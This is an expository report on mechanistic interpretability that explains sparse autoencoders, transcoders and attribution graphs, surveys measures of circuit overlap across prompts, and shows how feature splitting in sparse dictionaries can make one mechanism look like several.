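# How Sparse Dictionaries Distort Judgments of Whether Prompts Share a Circuit

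## Sparse dictionaries and the circuits drawn from them

Mechanistic interpretability is machine learning research that explains a neural network's outputs by the computation inside it. For language models, the explanation is usually a circuit, a graph whose nodes are internal units and whose edges show how strongly one unit affects another. Researchers draw circuits to represent the model's mechanism, meaning the computation it actually performs, and a circuit can misrepresent that mechanism.

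Researchers often want to compare circuits to learn whether a model uses one mechanism for all the prompts it answers correctly or a different mechanism for each kind of prompt. The answer affects how far they can generalise from the few prompts they have studied. A simple way to compare circuits is to draw one for each prompt and count the units they share. These units often come from a sparse dictionary rather than from the model itself. A sparse dictionary is an auxiliary network that researchers train to re-describe the model's internal activity as a short list of active units, so two researchers using different dictionaries can draw different circuits for the same model on the same prompt.

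### Inside a transformer

The models in this report are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words), give each token a vector called an embedding, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that later circuit work has kept. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. A layer "reads" from the stream by applying a matrix to it and "writes" to the stream by adding its output to it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

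Layers contain two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: a head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens (the attention pattern), takes a weighted mix of what the residual stream holds there, and adds a linear transformation of that mix to the stream at the current position. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and passes its input through a wide row of neurons, each with a simple nonlinearity. Writing $x$ for the residual stream at one position, a layer computes

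$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}),$$

and after the last layer one more matrix converts the stream into logits, a score for every possible next token.

Many neurons in the MLP blocks respond to a jumble of inputs, which makes them poor nodes for a circuit. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely cause is superposition, in which a model has more features (properties it represents, such as "this word starts with S") than dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so measuring one feature also picks up a little of the others. This interference is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present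 at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the smallest case, two features in a single dimension. In that case, every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but a readout that also sets negative values to zero recovers nearly all of that variance once the features are rare enough.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated features do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that orthogonal features would produce the same behavior if they were not aligned with the neuron axes. In both cases, the neuron is the wrong unit for a circuit.

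### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find the features' directions without a list of features to look for. Researchers record a model's activation vectors $x$ at one location, often billions of them, and train a network to rebuild each $x$ from a few directions out of a long list. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, an encoder computes

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i,$$

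where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a decoder then forms the reconstruction

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Each index $i$ is a latent. The number $f_i(x)$ is its activation, row $i$ of the encoder matrix $W_e$ determines which inputs activate it, and the unit vector $d_i$ is the direction it contributes. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and the number of latents is the dictionary's width. Training minimises

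$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on activations, and a higher $\lambda$ generally leaves fewer latents active. The average number of active latents per token is called L0, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. Later designs replaced this penalty with more direct controls. A TopK dictionary keeps only the $k$ largest activations, and a JumpReLU dictionary gives each latent its own threshold.

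No term in this loss measures whether a latent matches a feature of the model. Training favours accurate reconstruction from few active latents, and researchers hope that each latent will match exactly one feature as a by-product. Many papers nevertheless call the dictionary's units "features". Shi and colleagues call them "latents", on the grounds that their match with the model's features has yet to be established. Researchers also choose the number of latents, and this choice does not change how many features the layer has. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons.

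### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A circuit must describe both what activations contain and how MLP blocks turn one activation into another, but an SAE describes only what they contain. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) motivates a different kind of dictionary with the example of an SAE latent after an MLP block that fires on some prompt because an earlier latent for Polish surnames fired. An experiment on that prompt can confirm the link there, but it can't show whether an English surname would also have activated the later latent, or whether the Polish-surname latent sometimes fires without activating it. The MLP's nonlinearity makes the connection between the two latents different on every input.

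A transcoder has nearly the same architecture as an SAE and a different training target. It takes the MLP block's input and has to predict the block's output:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

$$\text{loss} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1 .$$

When transcoders replace the MLP blocks, the direct contribution of latent $i$ in one layer to latent $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is the product of two factors. The first is the activation $z_i(x)$, which depends on the prompt. The second is the dot product of latent $i$'s decoder vector with latent $j$'s encoder vector, which is set by the transcoders' weights and is the same for every prompt. How well this dot product describes the model depends on how closely the transcoders imitate the MLP blocks.

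The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a latent contribute to more than one layer's output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their method on it. At layer $\ell$ the latents' activations are $a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell)$, and the prediction of that layer's MLP output is a sum over the decoders of this layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

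Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has one encoder and a separate decoder for every layer it writes to. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The extra decoders are there because models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, which per-layer transcoders represent as a chain of near-duplicate latents. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen latents when they used per-layer transcoders. With the same model and prompt, the CLT collapsed the whole path into latents at layer 1.

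The dictionaries differ a good deal in size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 models with 163,840 latents each. The Gemma Scope transcoders in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) are about a tenth as wide, with L0 between 70 and 115 in the first eleven layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B with 32,768 latents at each of 36 layers and 360 active per token across all layers combined. That averages about ten per layer, so the total of 360 is not comparable with the L0 of a single-layer transcoder. Researchers who reuse existing dictionaries, such as those *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, also inherit a width and an L0 that somebody else chose.

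### Circuits from spliced autoencoders

One way to draw a circuit keeps the model intact and splices SAEs into it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. At each of these locations they rewrote the activation as

$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b + \epsilon(x),$$

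where $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The two sides are equal, so the model's behaviour does not change, but the latents are now separate variables that a researcher can alter one at a time. Each latent at each token position becomes a possible node of the circuit. So does each $\epsilon$, as an error node.

To score the nodes, Marks and colleagues need a number $m$ that captures the behaviour. For the pair of prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers" it is $\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when the model runs on the first prompt while the experimenter sets $a$ to its value from the second:

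$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

A large effect means that the node carries information about number that the choice of verb depends on. When a prompt has no counterpart, they set $a$ to zero instead. This is a form of ablation, which sets a unit's activation to zero, or to its average over some dataset, to see what changes.

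One model run for every latent would take far too long. A cheaper estimate, attribution patching, multiplies the slope of $m$ with respect to $a$ by the change in $a$:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all nodes at once. The estimate is too small in the layer 0 MLP and the early residual stream, so for their main experiments Marks and colleagues used the slopes at ten points between the two values (integrated gradients). Nodes whose score exceeds a threshold stay in the circuit. Edges get a similar score, which combines the upstream node's effect on the downstream node with the downstream node's effect on $m$. Because the scores are averages over a dataset of similar prompts, the circuit describes a task rather than a single prompt.

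For subject-verb agreement, sparse-dictionary circuits of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance when the experimenters set every other node to its average value. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. The dictionary circuit that the experimenters later labelled by hand has 86 nodes and accounts for only about a fifth of performance, so the circuit people can read is different from the one that explains most of the behaviour.

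### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues instead replace the model's MLP blocks with a CLT and study the substitute. On its own, the substitute only roughly matches the original. The largest one for their 18-layer research model produced the same top next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. So they build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original, record its attention patterns and the denominators of its normalisation steps (which rescale the residual stream), and hold both fixed. Then they add an error node at each position and layer to supply the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction. The outputs now agree exactly on that prompt, but they note that this does not guarantee the same mechanism.

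The attribution graph is a map of this local model. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active latents, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. With attention and normalisation fixed and the MLP blocks gone, latents act on one another linearly, and the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the source's activation times a virtual weight. (The term comes from Elhage and colleagues, who multiplied one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix to get the implicit connection between them.) To find $w_{s\to t}$, take the vectors that the source latent writes, follow them along the residual stream and through the fixed attention heads, and measure how far they line up with the target's encoder vector. For the part that stays in the residual stream at one position, this is simply

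$$\Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle .$$

This part is the same on every prompt. If it equals 0.5, it contributes 2 to the edge when the source has activation 4, and 0.5 when the source has activation 1. The part that travels through attention heads also depends on the attention pattern, so two prompts can give different edges between the same two latents.

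The edges into a latent sum to its total input before the threshold, so the graph fully accounts for each latent's activity if error nodes are included. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't explain their values. It also doesn't show why an attention head attended to a particular position. For example, if a story mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Aunt", the graph traces the output "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" without showing why the head attended there.

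Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale so that the edges into each node sum to one. Call the resulting matrix $A$. Its square holds the strengths of two-step paths, its cube those of three-step paths, and the sum

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of each node on each other node along paths of any length. They rank nodes by influence on the output tokens, keep the top ones until these cover 80% of the total, and then prune the remaining edges in a similar way at 98%. About one node in ten survives. The authors call the thresholds arbitrary, and the choice has a visible effect: for a prompt about an "International Advanced Security Group", a node threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes and the default of 0.8 left 55. A unit can be missing from a circuit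 because it fell just below the line.

### One prompt, from tokens to graph

The main worked example in *Circuit Tracing* uses a made-up organisation. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG", which its tokeniser encodes as a capital-letters marker followed by one word.

At the token "Digital", the CLT has three active latents that respond to the word "digital" in different letter cases and contexts. Other latents are active at "Analytics" and "Group". At the end of the prompt, another set of latents raises the probability of particular outputs. Some favour an acronym whose first letter is D, others favour one whose second letter is A, and latents in later layers favour "DA_" or "DAG". Edges run from the word latents, through the fixed attention heads, to the letter latents, then to the "say DAG" latents and the output token. Some edges go straight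 from a word to the output. Latents for being inside an acronym and for following an initial N add support. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The paper suggests that it may matter mainly through the attention patterns, which the method does not explain.

To make the graph readable, they group latents by hand into supernodes, sets of latents that play the same role on the prompt. The three "digital" latents become one supernode because all that matters here is that the word begins with D. They then test the graph in the original model by reversing the sign of every activation in a supernode, since setting activations to zero is often too weak to change the output. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" latents, as the graph predicts. Suppressing "say _A", a supernode with only one latent, made little difference to the output until they made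 the suppression five times as strong.

Suppose a second prompt contains "digital" in another letter case or context, and the model again turns it into a D. The second graph might contain one of the three "digital" latents, or none, even if the step from word to first letter is the same. Ameisen and colleagues found this problem in twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, completes with the word "during". No latent was active on all twelve, and the latents seemed to become less general as the CLT grew.

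Overlap between circuits is open to the same doubt. Marks and colleagues found significant overlap between their circuit for verb agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like") and the one for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"), and they concluded that Pythia-70M handles the two mostly the same way. They may well be right, but a dictionary in which single latents respond to two distinct features could also produce overlap. A difference or an overlap between two such graphs could therefore come from either the model or the dictionary.

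## What it means for two prompts to share a circuit

When researchers say that a model uses the same circuit on two prompts, they can mean that the same units are active, that the same connections link those units, that the same information passes along the connections, or that the same intervention, such as ablating one unit, changes the model's output in the same way on both prompts. These often occur together, but a count of shared latents is direct evidence only about the units.

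Several studies have compared circuits made of attention heads, MLP blocks or neurons. These are parts of the model itself, so no dictionary can have distorted the results. Even so, the studies found heads that carry different information on different prompts, and different components that do interchangeable work.

### Measures of sharing

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$ is the Jaccard index, the number of units in both divided by the number in either:

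$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}.$$

Suppose two prompts each have a circuit of 10 latents, and 8 of those latents are in both. The two circuits together contain 10 + 10 − 8 = 12 different latents, so the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67, even though each circuit shares 80% of its latents with the other. The overlap falls further when the circuits differ in size. If a circuit of 10 latents lies entirely inside a circuit of 40, the overlap is only 10/40, or 0.25.

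Some overlap arises by chance. Two random sets that each hold a fraction $p$ of all units have an expected overlap of about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.05 when $p$ is 10% and 0.18 when $p$ is 30%. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, correct for this by drawing random circuits of the same sizes and rescaling:

$$J_{\text{norm}} = \frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{1 - J_{\text{random}}}.$$

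A value of zero then means no more overlap than chance, and one means identical circuits. The correction matters less for latents, because two random sets of a few dozen latents, drawn from hundreds of thousands, would rarely overlap. But a latent that is active on most text can still appear in every circuit.

For larger sets of prompts, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, define a measure called Reuse@P. Given circuits $C_1, \dots, C_n$ for $n$ prompts, they first collect the units that appear in at least a share $P$ of the circuits:

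$$S_P = \Big\{ c : \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{c \in C_i\} \ge P \Big\}.$$

Reuse@P is the mean fraction of each prompt's circuit that consists of these common units:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

For the two circuits with 8 latents in common, Reuse@100% is 0.8. Reuse@50% is 1, because every latent appears in at least one of the two circuits. The same pair therefore scores 0.67, 0.8 or 1, depending on the measure.

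A strict threshold can hide a lot of sharing. Reuse@100% would be zero for the twelve "during" prompts of Ameisen and colleagues, which had no latent common to all of them. It would also be zero for twelve circuits drawn from the same twelve latents if each circuit lacked a different one, even though any two of those circuits would share 10 of the 12 latents, an overlap of 0.83.

The Jaccard index and Reuse@P only count units. Li and Subramani also define a specificity gap, which measures what happens when an experimenter ablates them. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the number of percentage points by which accuracy on task $A$ falls after ablation of task $B$'s circuit. With a set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$, the gap for task $A$ is

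$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|-1} \sum_{B \in \mathcal{T},\, B \ne A} \Delta_A^B .$$

If ablating a task's own circuit lowers its score by 60 points and ablating other tasks' circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the gap is 5. A gap near zero may mean that the tasks use the same mechanism, or that the circuits consist largely of parts that almost any task needs, such as an early MLP block that every later computation depends on. High overlap between circuits has the same two possible explanations, so overlap alone doesn't show that two tasks use the same algorithm.

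### Two tasks that reuse most of their attention heads

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT2-Medium that look quite different. In indirect object identification, the model reads a prompt such as "Matthew and Robert met at school. Robert gave a ring to" and should continue with "Matthew". In Colored Objects, it reads a list, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the pencil's colour.

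Both circuits were traced by path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on a contrasting prompt and lets the change reach only chosen later parts of the model. On the name task, some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads use this to steer later attention away from "Robert", and mover heads copy the remaining name. On the colour task, mostly the same heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice. Content gatherer heads then pass on which object the question is about, and mover heads copy a colour.

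With the threshold at the top 2% of heads, 25 of the 32 heads in either circuit belonged to both, a Jaccard index of 78%. Four heads belonged only to the name circuit: three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever token it attends to. Three content gatherer heads belonged only to the colour circuit. As a share of each circuit's own heads, the overlap was 86% for the name circuit and 89% for the colour circuit. Merullo and colleagues also traced a task in which the model must complete a later year than the one it has read. Only 3 of that circuit's 18 components were in the name circuit and 4 in the colour circuit. This suggests that two arbitrary tasks in this model would not overlap by as much as 78%, although Li and Subramani found heavy overlap between component circuits for unrelated tasks in other models.

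The inhibition heads are active on the colour task even though they are absent from the colour circuit. They attend to the colour words, but to the right and wrong colours alike. Their output is slightly harmful, since replacing it with output from another prompt improved the model's preference for the right colour by 1 to 3%.

GPT2-Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Intervening on the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as the name circuit predicts. The experimenters chose which colours to target, so the model might not be able to reach this accuracy by itself. But the experiment is good evidence that the connection from inhibition heads to mover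 heads works on both tasks. The heads are active and connected in the same way on both tasks, but they carry useful information only on the name task.

In a preliminary analysis of larger models, Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output for each task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL. Yet in GPT2-XL, five of the ten heads listed for the name task played the same role on the colour task, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover head, though they weren't among the top ten for that task. Someone who compared only the lists would have concluded that GPT2-XL handles the two tasks separately.

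### Connections and interchangeable circuits

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, measured shared components, shared connections and interchangeability in GPT-2 small. To test interchangeability, they ran the circuit for one task on prompts from another. They replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from a contrasting prompt that had a different answer, then measured the fraction of the model's performance that remained, which is the circuit's faithfulness. If the model uses one mechanism for both tasks, each circuit should be faithful on the other task's prompts.

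Every pair of tasks shared some heads and MLP blocks, with an overlap of about 0.25 or more. Edges overlapped much less, often by only 0.05 to 0.15. Two circuits can therefore share many components but connect them through largely different edges.

Different measures of circuit sharing can give very different results for the same pair of tasks. In one task the model names a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), and in the other it names a capital's country ("Tirana, the capital of" should lead to "Albania"). The node overlap was 0.58, among the higher values, but the edge overlap was not high. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The Jaccard index cannot capture this difference because it is the same in both directions. The category circuit is much larger than the others, which is probably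 why it works better on other tasks. Two tasks about choosing a larger number had a similar node overlap, 0.64, but each task's circuit was highly faithful on the other task.

Node overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 across all pairs, so overlap is informative. Circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits succeed, but Hanna and colleagues found that overlap predicts little between these extremes. The overlap of 0.67 in the example with 10 latents per circuit falls in this middle range.

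Circuits can also be interchangeable when they have few units in common. Nikankin and colleagues gave three vision-language models the same tasks in two forms, such as counting objects in a picture or in a list of words. They traced circuits of attention heads and MLP neurons and compared them at three places in the prompt: the picture or list, the question about it, and the last token, where the model produces its answer. The normalised overlap was close to zero at the picture or list, 12% at the question and 38% at the last token. The low overlap at the question is surprising because its wording is nearly the same in both forms.

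Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts of the circuits. In the circuit for text, they replaced the components that process the question with those that process it when the model sees a picture. Faithfulness stayed high, as it did when they swapped the components at the last token. Swapping the components that process the picture or list lowered faithfulness to the level of randomly chosen components. They conclude that different components do similar work on the question. Such redundancy is also a reason to distrust low overlap. When several components can do the same job, small differences in their scores may decide which of them pass the threshold for each circuit, making the two circuits look more different than the mechanisms are.

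### What the shared components carry

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked at shared heads and the information in their outputs. They posed 17 simple tasks both as instructions ("The capital city of Japan is") and as examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). To see what a head contributes, they multiplied its output by the matrix that normally produces the model's logits and took the ten highest-scoring tokens. They counted the head as a lexical task head on that prompt if any of these tokens was on a prepared list of words that describe the task, such as "city" for the capitals task. They counted it as a lexical task head for a prompting style if this happened on at least 10% of prompts.

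In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were common to instructions and examples. The threshold for sharing was lenient, since a head's output had to describe the task on only 10% of the prompts of each style. The 73% is also hard to compare with the 78% reported by Merullo and colleagues, who chose heads by their effect on the answer rather than by the words in their output.

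An intervention provides more convincing evidence. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' activations over prompts of one style, scaled them up and inserted them into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the activations came from instructions or from examples. Activations from a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, did not have the same effect, even though related tasks share some lexical task heads. One head in layer 16 illustrates why. In both prompting styles, its output decodes to "cities" when the task is to name a capital and to "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. The head therefore carries the same information across styles of prompt for a given task, but different information for each of the two tasks. The effect ranged from about 10% to 90% of task performance, so other components must carry much of the information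 on some tasks.

A different way of choosing heads gives nearly the opposite answer about prompting styles. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, by Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), also compares instructions with examples in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It selects the heads whose average output on informative prompts most raises the probability of the right answer when inserted into an uninformative prompt. The top 20 heads for each style had only 4 in common, a Jaccard index of 4/36, or 0.11. In Llama-3.2-3B they had 7 in common, an index of 0.21.

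The two results are compatible, because Yang and colleagues found that their lexical task heads are largely separate from the kind Davidson and colleagues studied. The model seems to represent a task in more than one way, and both styles share only some of these representations. But a researcher who had run only one of the studies could easily have drawn too broad a conclusion. The tracing method can matter just as much. Li and Subramani found an overlap of only 0.23 between the circuits that two methods produced for the same task, compared with 0.56 between the circuits that one method produced for two different tasks.

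### Signals between components

To compare what passes between components more systematically, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed a method called ACC++ that attaches a direction to every edge. It starts from the score that determines how strongly a head attends from the token at position $d$ to the token at position $s$:

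$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k (x_d^\top u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k^\top x_s).$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two positions, and $\Omega$ is the product of the head's query and key matrices. The right-hand side uses the singular value decomposition of $\Omega$ to split the score into channels. Channel $k$ contributes when the stream at $d$ has a component along $u_k$ and the stream at $s$ has one along $v_k$.

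Each residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, so we can calculate how much each earlier component adds through each channel. ACC++ ranks these contributions by their effect on the head's actual attention weight and removes them, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend where it did, and they become the edges of the circuit. The procedure needs no dictionary and no contrasting prompt, so it yields a separate circuit for every prompt.

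Franco and colleagues applied it to the name task, with 15 wordings and both orders of the names. They computed the Jaccard index between circuits in three ways, treating a circuit as a set of components, edges, or edges with their channels. Prompts with the same format grouped together more clearly at each finer level of detail. In GPT-2 small, the main division was between prompts where the answer is the first name and prompts where it is the second. One head in layer 9 copies the answer in both cases, but the signals that reach it point in partly opposite directions. When the answer comes second, a language model described the signal as "second item in a parallel pair". This cue isn't available when the answer comes first, and the model's descriptions are then more generic, referring to parallel or repeated structure. Franco and colleagues regard these descriptions as only suggestive.

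They also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and ran it on mGPT, a multilingual model, and on Gemma-2 2B. Most of the same heads and MLP blocks appeared in the circuits for all four languages, but the signals between these components were often specific to one language. In mGPT, the circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language within each order. This suggests that the four languages share some signals but not others. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped by language alone.

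Languages with closer family ties also had more similar circuits, with correlations between circuit distance and genetic distance of 0.88 in mGPT and 0.84 in Gemma-2 2B. Four languages make only six pairs, so these correlations are weak evidence. The channels are a choice of units too, even though they come from the model's own weights. A feature that lies between two channels could pass the threshold through one in Spanish and the other in French, and the method would then count one piece of information as two signals.

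### From shared latents to a shared mechanism

Sparse dictionaries ought to bring these kinds of sharing closer together. An attention head can carry "cities" on one prompt and "companies" on another. A latent is meant to stand for a single feature, so two prompts that activate the same latent should share the information as well as the unit. With transcoders, they should also share any connection between those latents that does not run through attention heads. If all this worked, counting shared latents would be a reasonable way to compare mechanisms. It depends on four premises:

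1. Each latent means the same thing on both prompts.
2. Each feature has one latent, so a feature that is present on both prompts activates the same latent on both.
3. The latents account for what the model computes, with nothing important left over.
4. The connections between the dictionary's latents match the connections in the model.

The premise that a latent means the same thing on both prompts fails for merged latents, which can respond to one feature on the first prompt and an unrelated feature on the second. The premise that each feature has one latent fails under feature splitting and under feature absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some prompts. Reconstruction error breaks the premise that the latents account for the whole computation. The premise about connections fails when a transcoder predicts the right MLP output through a different computation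 from the model's.

Which premise matters most depends on the conclusion. In the example with two circuits of 10 latents, someone might conclude from the 8 shared latents that the model does mostly the same thing on both prompts. That conclusion requires each of the 8 latents to represent the same feature on both prompts. If 4 of them are merged latents that respond to different features on the two prompts, the circuits share only 4 of 16 distinct features, an overlap of 0.25.

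The 2 latents left over in each circuit show that part of the mechanism differs only if each feature has a single latent. If the leftover latents on one prompt represent the same two features as those on the other, the prompts share all 10 features and the feature overlap is 1. The measured latent overlap is 0.67 whether or not the leftover latents represent the same features. Neither overlap includes the computation that the dictionary leaves out, which could be the same on the two prompts or entirely different.

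## How feature splitting makes one mechanism look like several

Feature splitting occurs when a dictionary represents one feature with several narrower latents, each of which fires in only some of the contexts where the feature is present. Two prompts that share the feature can then activate different latents for it, so the circuits built from those latents differ even though the model may use the same mechanism for both prompts.

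The term "feature splitting" comes from Bricken and colleagues, who saw it as they widened their dictionaries. Their 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, the dictionary had three, which together seemed to cover the same tokens as the original one, and with 16,384 it had many more.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, give an idealised version of a split. Suppose a latent in one dictionary fires with strength $z(x)$ on input $x$ and contributes the direction $d$. A second dictionary has several variants of this latent, all with direction $d$. Variant $i$ fires only on inputs in a set $A_i$, and these sets divide up all the inputs without overlapping:

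$$h_i(x) = z(x)\,\mathbb{1}\{x \in A_i\}, \qquad \sum_i h_i(x)\, d = z(x)\, d .$$

At most one variant is active at a time, and together the variants contribute exactly what the single latent did. Reconstruction error and L0 are therefore the same with or without the split, so neither can be used to detect it. In real splits, however, the variants' directions are usually similar rather than identical, and several variants can fire at once. Bricken and colleagues also found that latents at one width can both split and merge to form the latents at the next.

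### Why training produces narrow latents

In the idealised version, splitting leaves the training loss unchanged, so training neither discourages nor favours it. Splitting lowers the loss when each variant's direction can also encode some information about that variant's context.

Suppose a model represents the word "the" in a text about machine learning with two directions at right angles, one for the word and one for the topic, each with strength 1. A dictionary with a separate latent for each direction must activate both, so its sparsity penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent for "the" in machine learning text can point halfway between the two directions and reconstruct the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the combined latent has a lower penalty and a lower L0.

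Ten words and ten topics need 20 latents if each has its own, but 100 if every combination does. A narrow dictionary has no room for that many, though a wide one may. A stronger sparsity penalty also favors combined latents, because it gives more weight to having fewer active latents relative to reconstruction error. In a TopK dictionary, a combined latent takes up one of the $k$ places instead of two. As Bricken and colleagues widened their dictionaries, latents for a token or for a context gave way to latents for a token in a context. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that only a third of the latents in an SAE of twice the size represented new concepts. The others covered concepts similar to those in the smaller SAE, but more sparsely.

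A toy model in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) shows how general the incentive is. Two yes-or-no features, A and B, sometimes occur together. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents that never fire together: A without B, B without A, and both. The average number of active latents is

$$L_0^{\text{two}} = P(A) + P(B), \qquad L_0^{\text{three}} = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \wedge B),$$

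so three latents are sparser whenever the features ever co-occur. If each feature is present on 20% of tokens and both are present on 10%, L0 falls from 0.4 to 0.3. But a prompt with only A and a prompt with both A and B now have no latent in common, although A is present on both. The paper suggests choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest overall description of the data, which doesn't always favour the split.

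Splitting can lower a dictionary's total loss even when there is no second feature to combine with. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) generated activations from two round clouds of points. The obvious dictionary for this data has two latents, one per cloud. According to Shi and colleagues, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total loss than the best two-latent dictionary for every penalty weight up to about 7. Unlimited training data would not remove this advantage. Presumably the extra latents capture some of the scatter within each cloud.

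The effect of sparsity is less settled than the effect of width. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found more splits in sparser SAEs (those with lower L0) from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found nearly the opposite in a 64-neuron network that had learned three small parity tasks (deciding whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd). With a sparsity penalty weight of 0.1 or more, the number of features measured with the SAE levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01, it kept growing up to the widest dictionary, which was 16 times the width of the layer.

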